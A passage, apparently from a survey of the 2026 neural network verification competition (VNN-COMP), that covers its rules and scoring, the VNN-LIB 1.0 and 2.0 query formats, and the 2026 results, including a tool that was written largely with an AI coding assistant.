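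*Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) describes SV-COMP's public collection of tasks, which has 36,402 for C programs alone. During a training phase, the organisers run each tool on the relevant tasks and show everyone the results. Teams can then fix their tools and resubmit, or report errors in the tasks. A verifier often has to support its answer with a witness, a file that a separate program uses to check the answer.

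In *Competitions and Empirical Evaluations in Automated Reasoning*, Fichte, Järvisalo and colleagues report on a Dagstuhl seminar that brought together people from 15 such contests in October 2025. They credit the contests with making solvers more reliable, pushing developers past the limits of their current tools, and setting standards for experiments. Winterer and colleagues likewise say that the SAT Competition has spurred significant innovation. These are the judgements of people who run contests, and we can't know how SAT solving would have developed without one. The effect on file formats is easier to trace. In answer set programming, a form of logic programming, solvers used incompatible languages and shared no benchmarks until a competition pushed their developers towards a common format.

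### Four sets of rules

| | SAT Competition | SMT-COMP | SV-COMP | VNN-COMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies problems? | Competing teams and volunteers | Contributors to a public library | Contributors to a public collection | Competing teams and outsiders |
| Do teams see them first? | Not the other teams' new problems, in principle | The library, but not the selection | Yes | The networks and sample instances, but not the final instances |
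| Penalty for a wrong answer | Disqualification | A place below every solver with fewer errors in that division | −32 for a wrong proof, −16 for a false alarm | −150 |
| Reward for a right answer | Less time on the clock | One more problem solved | +2 for a proof, +1 for a violation | +10 |
| Must a tool back up "sat" or "violated"? | Yes | Only in a separate track | Yes | Yes |
| Must a tool back up "unsat" or "correct"? | Yes, with a proof | No, but one track tests which constraints cause the contradiction | In some categories | No |

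An error in VNN-COMP cancels 15 right answers, a penalty similar to SV-COMP's, where a wrong proof cancels 16. But SV-COMP's organisers know the expected answer to each task, so they can recognise a wrong proof even if every tool makes the same mistake. VNN-COMP's organisers usually don't know it, so a tool that wrongly returns "unsat" loses points only if another tool produces a valid counterexample.

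Brix and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case where no instance in a benchmark has a counterexample, a program that immediately answered "unsat" every time would look like a perfect verifier. They suggested requiring each benchmark to include some instances likely to be "sat", and adding a category for tools that can prove their "unsat" answers. The 2026 rules still do not require proofs.

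The SAT Competition offers one way to introduce a proof requirement gradually. Solvers whose techniques do not yet support proofs can enter its Experimental Track, but they receive an award only if they outperform one of the top three Main Track solvers. VNN-COMP could similarly reward proofs without excluding tools that cannot produce them.

SAT Competition's *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers* include publishing the source code, whereas VNN-COMP accepts PyRAT, CEA-List's closed-source verifier.

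### From February to July

Wooding sent the 2026 call for participation on 21 February. The organisers and teams met online on 2 April to discuss the rules, which became final in May. From April to June, participants and outsiders proposed and discussed benchmarks on GitHub, where the organisers keep separate public threads for rules, benchmarks and tools.

The timetable tends to slip. The call set a 30 June deadline for tools, but Ladner and colleagues report that the tools arrived by mid-July. That left less than two weeks to run 13 tools from 11 teams before the results presentation at SAIV on 24 July. The 2025 deadline had also moved by two weeks.

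The teams vote on the benchmarks. If at least half of the participants choose a benchmark, it goes into the regular track. A benchmark with fewer votes, but at least one, goes into the extended track. In 2026 every benchmark got at least one vote. The organisers score both tracks.

To submit a tool, a team enters the address of its code and the exact version to use on a web page. The evaluation system then starts an Amazon cloud machine, installs the tool, runs it on the benchmarks the team has selected, displays the output live and shuts the machine down. The process has to run without human help, so the team must supply scripts that install the tool, obtain any licences, prepare each instance and run the tool on it. Teams can repeat the test as often as they like before the deadline.

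Teams choose from three types of machine. One has 64 virtual processors and no GPU, another has 32 virtual processors and a GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory, and the third has 8 virtual processors and an older GPU with 16 gigabytes. In 2026, ten tools used the machine with the 24-gigabyte GPU, three used the one without a GPU, and none used the one with the older GPU.

Whoever proposes a benchmark sets its time limits, which can total at most six hours. A benchmark could have six instances of an hour each, for example, or 100 instances of 3.6 minutes each. Some tools are slow to start, so the organisers measure each tool's startup time on trivial networks and adjust its limits to compensate.

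### What the points reward

A right answer earns 10 points, whether it is "sat" or "unsat", and a wrong one costs 150. A timeout, a crash or an "unknown" counts as 0. The organisers add up each tool's points on a benchmark and rescale them so that the best tool gets 100:

benchmark score = 100 × (tool's points) / (best tool's points)

The total score is the sum of the benchmark scores. Suppose tool A solves 50 instances without an error, while tool B solves 55 and gets one wrong.

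| Tool | Right | Wrong | Points | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| B | 55 | 1 | 550 − 150 = 400 | 80 |

B solved more instances but lost by a wide margin. It would have needed 65 right answers to draw level.

The penalty discourages guessing. If a tool is right with probability p, a guess earns 10p − 150(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only when p is above 15/16, or about 94%. This assumes that every error is detected. If the other tools find only half of the missed counterexamples, guessing "unsat" gains points on average when p is above 87.5%. Winterer and colleagues make a similar calculation for SMT-COMP's overall ranking, where a single error in a division loses twice as many points as a perfect result earns. They estimate that entering a possibly buggy solver that can solve everything is still worthwhile if the chance of an error in each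 division is below a third.

Rescaling gives every benchmark the same weight, regardless of how many instances it contains or how many the tools solve. If the best tool solves 100 instances without an error, each right answer is worth one point of the benchmark score, but if it solves only two, each is worth 50. Tools therefore gain a lot from solving one more instance of a very hard benchmark. Penalties grow in the same proportion, so a wrong answer loses a tool 15 points on the easier benchmark and 750 on the harder one, which is more than it could earn from perfect scores on seven benchmarks.

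Equal weighting also favours tools that can handle many benchmarks. A tool that cannot read a benchmark's networks can miss up to 100 points, which its developers could probably gain more easily by supporting a new type of layer than by improving their main algorithm. Brix and colleagues consider this a valuable incentive to make methods widely applicable, despite the extra work for new teams.

Since 2025, a tool's speed has not affected its score as long as it finishes within the time limit. A tool should therefore work on every instance until it finds an answer or runs out of time. A user with thousands of queries would instead want a tool that gives up early on queries it cannot solve. Brix and colleagues suggested a single time limit for each benchmark, which would reward giving up early, but the 2026 rules keep a separate limit for each instance.

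### Why the rules changed

The 2020 event was a "friendly competition" without a winner. Each team ran its own tool on its own hardware, which ranged from 4 to 40 processors and from 16 to 756 gigabytes of memory, so the running times were not comparable. In 2021 the organisers moved the competition to Amazon machines and began to rank the tools. They installed each tool by hand, often after debugging it with its developers. The automated system replaced manual installation in 2022 and allowed the organisers to use more benchmarks.

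Scoring in 2021 was more complicated than it is today. A correct answer earned 10 points, or only 1 if a simple attack could find a counterexample. The fastest tool on each instance got 2 extra points and the second fastest got 1. A tool lost 100 points for an error, and when tools disagreed, the majority answer counted as correct.

In 2022 the organisers replaced majority voting, which can give the wrong answer when one tool finds a counterexample that all the others missed. Under the current rule, a tool that answers "sat" must produce its counterexample. If the counterexample is valid, the tools that answered "unsat" are wrong. If it is invalid, the tool that answered "sat" takes the penalty. SMT-COMP has no such test in its main track. Its organisers drop a problem if the correct answer is unknown and two otherwise error-free solvers disagree.

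Counterexamples proved hard to check. *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report* (Wu, November 2025) told participants that some inputs violated a property on one machine but not on another. The organisers therefore published two sets of results, which differed only in the order of fifth and sixth place, and tightened the check in 2026.

The 2022 rules also let people without a tool propose benchmarks if a team endorsed them. The same rules made random instances compulsory. The organisers later raised the penalty from 100 to 150 points, and in 2024 they introduced the two tracks. They dropped the speed bonus in 2025, probably because startup times had always made it unreliable. Brix and colleagues had already called the correction for startup time flawed and noted that startup could take longer than solving an easy instance. In 2021, the choice of correction was one of the details that affected third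 place.

In 2025 the organisers also introduced short papers modelled on SV-COMP's, which give academics a reason to do engineering work that might otherwise earn them little credit. According to VNN-COMP, only tools and benchmarks that take part in the competition are eligible for a short paper.

### Tuning

Participants may adjust their tools for each benchmark. Brix and colleagues explain that settings can greatly affect how well many of the best tools perform. The competition therefore measures how well a tool performs when its developers configure it.

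Teams use this freedom to different degrees. In the 2025 report by Kaulen and colleagues, NNV's developers say they tailor their approach to each benchmark, while NeuralSAT's developers say their tool needs no tuning.

The organisers' main safeguard is choosing instances at random. According to the 2026 VNN-COMP website, proposers should supply a program that generates instances from a random seed, and in 2025 participants had to fix their settings before the final instances became public. Teams therefore cannot prepare for particular images, but they can still prepare for the network, which stays the same. Brix and colleagues suggested generating random networks too, or restricting tuning on some benchmarks, but in 2026 the developers still supplied their own settings.

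Other communities disagree about how much preparation is desirable. At the Dagstuhl seminar, Malte Helmert of the University of Basel said that the automated planning competition can use a type of problem only once, because the real difficulty is adapting to an unfamiliar one. The SMT community now gives solver developers more time to prepare. *Call for Benchmarks 2026* (Schurr, 2026) explains that they used to have only about a month to work on new problems, which was too short, so SMT-COMP draws on the previous year's library instead. VNN-COMP falls between the two, with about seven and a half weeks between the 2026 deadlines for benchmarks and tools.

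I think it depends on what the contest is for.

Early access to new problems helps developers extend their tools to handle them, while late access gives a better idea of how the tools would perform for an outside user.

### Participants as judges

Teams have a reason to vote for benchmarks that suit their own tools. The Dagstuhl panel on benchmarks saw this bias in many contests. Fichte and colleagues report that benchmark problems often come from a small group of contributors and from areas where current tools already do well, and that a different mix of problems can change the ranking.

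The extended track partly remedies this, because a benchmark needs only one vote to be scored there. The vote also protects small teams, which would otherwise have to support every unusual network that someone proposes. But few tools can handle a benchmark from a new application at first, so it is likely to end up outside the regular track.

Participants also have a say in SV-COMP, where a jury with representatives of the registered tools helps resolve disputes. VNN-COMP stands out for how many of its organisers compete. Seven of the nine people who wrote the 2026 report work at institutions that entered a tool, and in 2025 members of the tool teams reviewed the short papers. SMT-COMP excludes organisers who have a solver in the contest from decisions about faulty problems and unclear rules. It also derives its random seed partly from the opening value of a New York stock index, so that nobody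 can steer the selection. Ladner and colleagues list no comparable provisions for VNN-COMP. Its main protection is that the organisers publish the benchmarks and results for anyone to examine.

### Who pays for the machines?

In 2022 most of the Amazon machines cost about three dollars an hour. At that price, running one tool on all 25 benchmarks of 2025 could cost up to 450 dollars, not counting test runs. ETH Zurich's SRI Lab paid for the teams' test runs in 2022, when ETH Zurich also had a tool in the competition. Brix and colleagues considered accepting tools year-round but did not know who would fund the computing.

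Older contests have the same problem on a larger scale. SMT-COMP used almost ten years of processor time in 2025, and its organisers reduced the number of problems for 2026. SMT-COMP runs mainly on a cluster at LMU Munich, which SV-COMP also uses.

VNN-COMP's organisers responded in 2026 by publishing their evaluation platform. A team can install it on its own server and test a tool there under the same procedure as on Amazon's machines, without using the competition's budget. Ladner and colleagues say this will also make it easier to stop using Amazon altogether. They assume that every team has access to a suitable server, and ask any team that doesn't to let them know.

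## How are verification problems written down?

VNN-COMP can compare 13 tools only if they can all read the same problems. Each problem has a time limit and two files, one containing the network in the ONNX format and the other containing the query in VNN-LIB.

The first competition, in 2020, had no common format. When Botoeva (2020) offered networks for vertical collision avoidance in *2020 Benchmark Proposal*, another participant asked whether there were ONNX versions and how to check that the networks were running correctly, for instance whether the inputs needed scaling. If the scaling is wrong, a proof can still be valid, but it will cover the wrong inputs. Johnson (2020) described the contest in *VNN-COMP 2020 Call for Participation* as primarily a way to share and standardise benchmarks.

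### SMT-LIB and VNN-LIB 1.0

The format for neural network verification problems was modeled on SMT-LIB, the common language of SMT solvers. An SMT-LIB file declares variables and lists formulas about them, and the solver determines whether any values satisfy all the formulas. The standard defines each symbol, including those for arithmetic, so a program that produces SMT-LIB files can work with any solver that supports the kind of formula it uses. Clark Barrett co-wrote version 2.0 of SMT-LIB in 2010, and in 2019 he and Armando Tacchella agreed to lead the search for a format for neural networks.

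Tacchella and Luca Pulina, who had built NEVER, developed VNN-LIB with two colleagues. The competition adopted a preliminary version in 2021, and *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet* (Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2023) described the standard. It uses ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) for the network, a format engineers already used to move trained networks between software frameworks. An ONNX file contains the weights and a graph of the network's operations. The standard uses a subset of SMT-LIB for the property.

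The query y ≥ 2.5 for the small network from the first section consists of five constraints:

```
(assert (>= X_0 -1.0))
(assert (<= X_0 1.0))
(assert (>= X_1 -1.0))
(assert (<= X_1 1.0))
(assert (>= Y_0 2.5))
```

Each `assert` adds a constraint, and all of them must hold at once. The comparison sign comes before the two values it compares. Numbering starts at 0, so X_0 is x1 and X_1 is x2. The first two lines confine x1 to [−1, 1], and the next two do the same for x2. The last line describes the violation, an output of at least 2.5. Since the violation includes 2.5, "unsat" proves that y stays strictly below 2.5. The weights are all in the ONNX file.

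A local robustness problem needs a longer file but little new notation. For an image of a 7, the last line becomes a list of alternatives, (or (>= Y_0 Y_7) (>= Y_1 Y_7) …), with one entry for each of the nine wrong digits. Each of the 784 pixels needs a lower and an upper bound, for a total of 1,568. The competition's largest image classifier has 150,528 inputs, so its file needs more than 300,000 bounds.

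### What was wrong with version 1.0

Roy and colleagues criticise version 1.0 for having no formal syntax, formal semantics or numeric types, and for covering only one network with one input and one output.

Without a formal syntax, each team wrote its own parser, and the parsers accepted slightly different languages. Stanley Bak's example parser for the competition in effect became the definition. The documentation of *vnnlib*, an early Python package for reading the files, defines the language the package accepts as a superset of what Bak's parser could read.

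The published description could not settle every dispute either. Demarchi and colleagues allow a pixel to be named by row and column or by a single number. They say the single number counts row by row, but their formula counts column by column. In a 28-by-28 image, the pixel in row 2 and column 3 (counting from 0) is number 59 by the text and 86 by the formula. The mismatch is presumably a slip, but a tool that followed the formula would apply the bounds to a transposed image.

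Because only a single network was allowed, users had to merge several networks, or several copies of one, into a single ONNX file before verification. Roy and colleagues object that engineers then deploy a different file from the one that was verified, and that a verifier cannot reuse information about one copy when analysing another.

Some benchmarks also had to include part of the property in the network itself. LinearizeNN, a benchmark based on a controller for taxiing aircraft, tests whether the controller's output stays close to a linear function of its input. Ladner and colleagues report that VNN-LIB could not express a condition on the input and the output together, so the benchmark adds a connection that carries the inputs past the other layers to the end of the network, and a final layer that computes the linear formulas. The same method would work for the property y ≥ x1 on the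 small network. A new last layer would compute d = y − x1, and the verifier would search for an input with d < 0.

It is unclear whether version 1.0 ruled out such conditions. Roy and colleagues say it had the same arithmetic operations as version 2.0, while Ladner and colleagues say it lacked linear arithmetic constraints, among other things. In practice, it depended on the parser. The one in NNV's *ONNX & VNNLIB Support* returns lower and upper bounds on the inputs and separate constraints on the outputs, so its output cannot represent a constraint that links inputs to outputs.

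The *ml4acopf* benchmark is based on a neural network that predicts how to run a power grid. The property to verify limits how far the predictions may violate the grid's physical constraints, which involve sines and cosines. VNN-LIB has no trigonometric functions, so the benchmark merges the predictor with a second component that computes the violations. The original predictor contains only weighted sums and ReLUs, so much of the difficulty of the merged network comes from the property. VNN-LIB 2.0 wouldn't have helped, because it offers only addition, subtraction and multiplication.

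Without numeric types, a query does not specify whether the verifier should treat the network as a function on real numbers or on the rounded numbers that a computer uses. Two verifiers can then give opposite answers to the same file, each correct under the number system it assumes.

The missing semantics matters most to developers who want to prove that a verifier is sound, or that a program translates properties into queries correctly. Such proofs require a mathematical definition of what each query means, but version 1.0 had only examples and conventions.

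### Version 2.0

Work on a replacement began at the University of Western Australia. Daggitt (2025) wrote in *Request for comment on v2.0 of the VNNLIB standard* that two of his master's students, Ann Roy and Allen Antony, were drafting it with help from the original Italian team. He hoped the 2026 competition would adopt it. The final version came out in December 2025.

A query now begins by declaring its networks. For the small network, the declaration is:

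```
(vnnlib-version 2.0)
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
```

X is a list of two real numbers, and Y is a list of one. The assertions are written as before, except that X_0 becomes X[0]. The name f is only a label, and the user tells the verifier which ONNX file it stands for. The verifier matches inputs and outputs by their order, not their names, so engineers can re-export a network from different software without rewriting the query.

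A declaration can list several inputs, such as an image and a set of measurements. It can also name a value inside the network, so a query can restrict what an inner layer computes. The user must identify that value by its name in the ONNX file, so these queries can break when the export changes the names.

Types work much as they do in a programming language. Both sides of a comparison must have the same type, and the standard does not convert between types, even where this would be safe. A user who wants floating-point behaviour declares a type such as float32, while the type real explicitly allows the verifier to ignore rounding. Roy and colleagues chose this compromise because a strict standard would have excluded many existing verifiers.

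### Comparing two copies of a network

Monotonicity is a property that needs two runs of the same network. For the small network, one such property is that y never falls when x1 rises and x2 stays the same. A counterexample is a pair of inputs, so the query declares the network twice:

```
(vnnlib-version 2.0)
(declare-network f
  (declare-input A real [2])
  (declare-output B real [1]))
(declare-network g
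  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input C real [2])
  (declare-output D real [1]))

(assert (and (>= A[0] -1.0) (<= A[0] 1.0)))
(assert (and (>= A[1] -1.0) (<= A[1] 1.0)))
(assert (and (>= C[0] -1.0) (<= C[0] 1.0)))
(assert (<= A[0] C[0]))
(assert (== A[1] C[1]))
(assert (> B[0] D[0]))
```

The first three assertions keep the inputs in range. The next two require that C has the same x2 as A and an x1 at least as large. The last describes the violation, in which A's output is larger than C's. The answer is "unsat". Because x1 has a positive weight in both ReLUs, raising it cannot lower either one.

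The same property fails for x2. With x1 = 0, raising x2 from −1 to 0 lowers y from 1 to 0, so a query with the roles of x1 and x2 exchanged is "sat".

Analysing the two copies separately would prove nothing here, because each output can lie anywhere in [0, 2], which allows B to be larger than D. The verifier has to use the relation between the inputs. The line `(equal-to f)` helps by guaranteeing that both copies have the same weights, so any bound on a neuron that holds for one copy also holds for the other over the same inputs.

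For networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining, the standard has a similar declaration, `isomorphic-to`. This declaration also allows the two networks to use different number types, for example when engineers have compressed one of them. But because the standard bans comparisons between number types, a query cannot directly compare a 32-bit output with a 16-bit one. The user would have to declare that both networks use real numbers and accept the risk of rounding errors.

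### Network theories, and the gap in ONNX

An SMT-LIB file contains the whole problem, so the standard can define its meaning completely. A VNN-LIB query depends on a separate ONNX file that contains the network. If users had to write the network into the query, verifiers would work on a translation instead of the file that engineers run. But using ONNX ties VNN-LIB to a format that its designers don't control and that keeps changing. ONNX numbers its successive sets of operations, and tools support particular ones. For example, the change log of CAISAR, a platform that runs several verifiers, specifies set 13.

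Roy and colleagues deal with this by defining VNN-LIB in terms of a "network theory", a list of everything that a network format has to supply before a query about it has a meaning. The main items are:

- the number types, and the set of values that each contains;
- the rules for which models fit which declarations;
- a way to refer to values inside a model;
- a test for whether two models have the same structure;
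- the mathematical function that each model computes;
- the meaning of arithmetic and comparisons.

A query is then the question of whether any inputs make every assertion true, when the functions supplied by the theory determine all the other values. If a new version of ONNX adds a number type, only the network theory has to change. Real-valued queries work the same way but use a second theory, in which real is the only type and every model is a function on real numbers.

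The team also wrote the definitions in Agda, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and published them in April as *VNNLIB 2.0* (2026). The Agda version is good evidence that the definitions are consistent with one another, and it gives developers a precise specification to use if they want to prove a verifier correct. It doesn't show whether any existing verifier is correct.

The main thing missing is a complete network theory for ONNX, which has no formal semantics, only documentation that describes its operations informally. A working group has been developing a formal semantics for part of ONNX since 2024, but Roy and colleagues found no announced release date. Until it is released, a VNN-LIB query has an exact meaning only if everyone agrees on what the network computes. The 2026 competition named ONNX Runtime 1.26.0 as the reference for checking counterexamples.

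The verifier reads the ONNX version from the model files, and at present it should report an error if two files in the same query use different operation sets. An engineer comparing an old network with its replacement may therefore have to convert one of them first.

### From a requirement to a query

Few people are likely to write these files by hand. In a talk about Vehicle, the language that compiles readable properties into queries, Daggitt (2026), in *Formal Verification of Neural-Cyber-Physical systems*, showed how far a query can be from the requirement behind it. His example is a car that must stay on a road in a crosswind, with a network f that steers using the current and previous readings of a position sensor. An ordinary mathematical proof shows that the car never leaves the road, however long it drives, provided that

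|f(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25 whenever |x| ≤ 3.25 and |y| ≤ 3.25

The proof also assumes limits on the sensor error and on how fast the wind can change. Only the inequality concerns the network, so the verifier checks only that.

The network takes rescaled readings x0 and x1, with x = 8·x0 − 4 and y = 8·x1 − 4. Substituting these turns the expression between the bars into f + 16·x0 − 8·x1 − 4. An absolute value can reach 1.25 in two ways, so Vehicle produces two queries. One looks for

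16·x0 − 8·x1 + f ≤ 2.75

and the other for

−16·x0 + 8·x1 − f ≤ −5.25

with both inputs between 0.09375 and 0.90625. If both are "unsat", the inequality holds. Someone who wrote these lines by hand could easily get a sign or a constant wrong, and the verifier would have no way to notice. Vehicle removes that risk if its own translation is correct, although the user still has to choose the right requirement.

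### Adoption in 2026

All 24 benchmarks in the regular track of the 2026 competition came with specifications in both version 1.0 and version 2.0. Ladner and colleagues take the version 2.0 specifications as a sign that the community wants to verify more complex properties. But tools fell back on version 1.0 when a version 2.0 specification contained a construct they did not support. A team could compete in the whole regular track without supporting version 2.0. SobolBox, for example, accepted only version 1.0.

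The extended track was the better test, because four of its benchmarks existed only in version 2.0. Judging by their names, one checks monotonicity on ACAS Xu, another compares isomorphic networks on ACAS Xu, a third uses nonlinear constraints for a cruise control system, and the fourth concerns a network with several kinds of input. Together they had 200 of the competition's 3,618 instances. CORA's developers listed both ACAS Xu benchmarks among their entries, and PyRAT's developers listed all four.

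Daggitt's team has tried to make the change easy by supplying ready-made parsers. Daggitt's *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (2025) reported that these ran between 2 and 1,000 times faster than the parsers of some existing verifiers. The speed matters for files with hundreds of thousands of bounds. VNN-LIB's Python package can also convert a query into the form used in earlier competitions, so developers can keep most of their old code.

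Verifiers do not have to support the whole language. The standard includes a command that makes a tool list its capabilities, and VNN-LIB's Solver Database collects these lists so that users can search for a verifier that handles, for example, convolutions and polynomial constraints. Community members have proposed adding derivatives of networks and a common format for proofs of "unsat" answers. The competition's organisers aim to end the fallback to version 1.0 and move fully to version 2.0 in 2027.

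## What have the competition results shown since 2020?

α,β-CROWN has won every competition since the organisers began to rank tools in 2021.

| Year | Tools | First | Second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 8 | no ranking | no ranking |
| 2021 | 12 | α,β-CROWN | VeriNet |
| 2022 | 11 | α,β-CROWN | MN-BaB |
| 2023 | 7 | α,β-CROWN | Marabou |
| 2024 | 8 | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT |
| 2025 | 7 | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT |
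| 2026 | 13 | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck |

α,β-CROWN had its clearest win in 2024, when it came first on all 21 benchmarks, according to the University of Illinois' *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification*. NeuralSAT came second that year, according to George Mason University's *George Mason’s ROARS lab retains its ranking as a leader* (2025). Eight teams submitted tools in 2025, but one withdrew during the evaluation. The seven remaining tools all returned in 2026, along with six others. These 13 tools came from 11 teams because Stony Brook and Vanderbilt entered two each.

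The number of benchmarks rose to 25 in 2025 and 30 in 2026. No benchmark has used a larger network than VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters that Bak proposed as a benchmark in 2022.

### The 2026 ranking

The regular track had 3,373 instances across 24 benchmarks, so the highest possible score was 2,400. The results in the table come from Ladner and colleagues, and the 2025 places come from Kaulen and colleagues.

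| Place | Tool | Score | Instances solved | "Sat" | "Unsat" | Place in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1,182 | 1,982 | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 1,161 | 1,947 | – |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 1,093 | 1,586 | 3 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 998 | 1,639 | 2 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 963 | 1,028 | 5 |
| 6 | CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 898 | 878 | 4 |
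| 7 | Bright | 1,000.5 | 2,048 | 1,022 | 1,026 | – |
| 8 | n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | 1,045 | 632 | – |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 1,007 | 544 | – |
| 10 | ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 | 759 | 799 | – |
| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 695 | 683 | 6 |
| 12 | SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 | 355 | 204 | 7 |
| 13 | Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 | 254 | – |

α,β-CROWN had the top score, alone or jointly, on 21 of the 24 benchmarks, and Vibecheck on 15. The 65.4 points between them are less than a tool can earn on a single benchmark.

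More than half of that gap, 38.9 points, comes from a benchmark of traffic-sign classifiers. Many neurons in these networks output only +1 or −1, depending on the sign of their input. A small change to the image usually doesn't change these outputs, so the gradient gives an attack no direction to follow. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 instances, Vibecheck for 22 and PyRAT for one. No tool proved any of the properties. The largest part of the winner's lead therefore came from finding counterexamples, although most of its developers' papers are about other topics.

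Errors had the opposite effect on scores. The α,β-CROWN team proposed SoundnessBench, a set of problems, some with deliberately hidden counterexamples. α,β-CROWN solved 59 of the 60 instances but got the other one wrong, so it scored lower than Vibecheck, which solved 53 and made no errors. Without that error, α,β-CROWN would have won by about 93 points.

NeuralSAT was penalised for 94 answers on two benchmarks and scored 0 on both. The organisers count a negative total on a benchmark as 0, so errors on one benchmark don't reduce a tool's points on others. If NeuralSAT had answered "unknown" in those cases, it would have earned about 140 more points and overtaken PyRAT.

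In the extended track, α,β-CROWN solved all 245 instances and scored the maximum of 600. Vibecheck scored 574 and PyRAT 478.

### A result that needs checking

α,β-CROWN's worst benchmark was ViT, which tests the robustness of two small vision transformers, image classifiers built around the attention operation that language models use. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties and Vibecheck 111. ACT, a new tool from the University of New South Wales that finished tenth overall, answered "unsat" on all 200.

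This may be a real advance, but the competition could not have detected errors in those answers. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, had removed the images for which a strong attack found a counterexample. The team warns that the remaining instances may not expose unsound verifiers.

ACT's answers on ViT are open to doubt because it solved only 49 of 200 instances on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of ordinary image classifiers, and took ten penalties on other benchmarks. But a property that survives a strong attack is quite likely to be true. Without ACT's answers, α,β-CROWN would have scored 100 on ViT instead of 61.5, and Vibecheck about 90 instead of 55.5.

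### How much a plain verifier can solve

SuperSimple, Kaulen's deliberately minimal entry, gives an idea of how hard the benchmarks are. It uses only an attack and the bounds from CROWN and α-CROWN, without branching, and it ran on the machine without a GPU. It still solved 46% of the instances in the regular track, about half as many as α,β-CROWN, and finished ahead of four tools that were more elaborate.

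SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. SafeNLP, a benchmark of sentence classifiers that contains almost a third of all the instances, accounts for 662 of SuperSimple's 1,007 counterexamples. Without SafeNLP, the figures fall to 66% and 24%. So an ordinary attack finds most of the counterexamples that any tool finds, while most of the proofs need more than good bounds, usually branching. SuperSimple's lack of a GPU may also explain part of the difference.

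Kaulen also wanted to identify benchmarks that have become too easy to reveal differences between modern verifiers. One candidate is MalBeWare, a set of malware classifiers, where SuperSimple solved 149 of 150 instances. Another is *cora*, a set of image classifiers, where SuperSimple solved 147 of 180 instances and the best tools solved 152. The time limit for *cora* averaged only 30 seconds per instance, so nearly every instance was either easy or too hard to solve in that time.

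SuperSimple proved nothing on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, another set of image classifiers. The α,β-CROWN team had deliberately made these benchmarks harder by filtering out the images that plain CROWN could settle. A benchmark's difficulty therefore depends on how its proposers selected the instances, as well as on the networks.

### What remains unsolved

α,β-CROWN solved every instance in 13 of the 24 benchmarks, including ACAS Xu and VGGNet16. It left 209 instances unsolved in the whole track, and 190 of them concern the robustness of image classifiers in just five benchmarks: ViT, CIFAR-100, *cora*, TinyImageNet and Challenging Certified Training.

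A network's size is a poor guide to which problems remain, because a tool that can load a very large network may still fail on a small one with a different architecture. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGGNet16, which has 138 million parameters, but failed 77 times on two vision transformers (ViTs), each less than 1/1,800 the size. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because some of the VGGNet16 properties allow only a single pixel to change, and the ViT proposers had removed the easy instances.

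Kaulen's Challenging Certified Training benchmark gives a better idea of where the best verifier fails. He took six classifiers trained to be easier to verify and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 robustness properties for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per run. About 5% of the 60,000 runs timed out. He then picked ten properties per network: two that took under 10 seconds, two that took 10 to 100 seconds, three that took longer but finished, and three that timed out.

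In the competition, the time limit averaged six minutes. α,β-CROWN came first, solving 38 of the 60 instances, followed by Vibecheck with 33, NeuralSAT with 20 and PyRAT with 16. The selection probably put α,β-CROWN at a disadvantage, since Kaulen had chosen the instances by its running times.

### Vibecheck

Vibecheck, from Stanley Bak's group at Stony Brook, came second, and the group's other tool, nnenum, came eleventh. Bak and Doug Wehbe built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code. They call it "vibe-coded", meaning that a language model, mostly Anthropic's Opus 4.8, wrote the code from their instructions.

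nnenum solved 1,378 instances and Vibecheck solved 3,108, partly because nnenum uses no GPU and handles mainly ReLU networks, while Vibecheck entered every benchmark. But Vibecheck also did much better on networks that both tools could handle. On MetaRoom, a set of classifiers for images from a moving camera, it solved 99 of 100 instances, while nnenum solved 52.

Vibecheck took no penalties, despite being written so quickly. The most convincing evidence that its answers were correct comes from SAT ReLU, a benchmark of logic puzzles encoded as networks, whose proposer knew the right answers in advance. Vibecheck answered all 100 instances correctly. It also gave no wrong answers on SoundnessBench, where hidden counterexamples led to errors by α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. These results are good evidence against common bugs, but a wrong proof on another benchmark would have gone unnoticed unless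 a rival tool found a counterexample.

The near-win suggests that success in the competition depends mostly on implementing known methods efficiently and supporting many kinds of network. A coding assistant is well suited to help with both because the main algorithms are in published papers, several leading tools are open source, and a developer can measure each change by rerunning the benchmarks. Bak and Wehbe also probably had most of the networks from the start, since 15 of the 24 regular benchmarks have a year from 2022 to 2024 in their names.

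Vibecheck's results are much weaker evidence of new ideas, because human researchers had already developed the techniques it combines, from zonotopes to mixed integer programming. The exception may be its branch-and-bound solver for GPUs, which the developers call "maybe new". Ladner and colleagues do not report how Vibecheck performs without that solver, so its contribution is unknown.

Bak had years of experience with nnenum and helps run the competition, so he knew which techniques to ask for and how the scoring worked. The result does not show that someone without that expertise could have done the same.

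The benchmarks that exist only in the new query language may better test what Vibecheck can do when it has less to copy. On a network with several kinds of input, Vibecheck and α,β-CROWN each solved all 50 instances, and no other tool solved any. On comparisons between two ACAS Xu networks, Vibecheck solved 38 of 50 instances, behind PyRAT with 40 and α,β-CROWN with all 50.

### Coverage counts for more than strength

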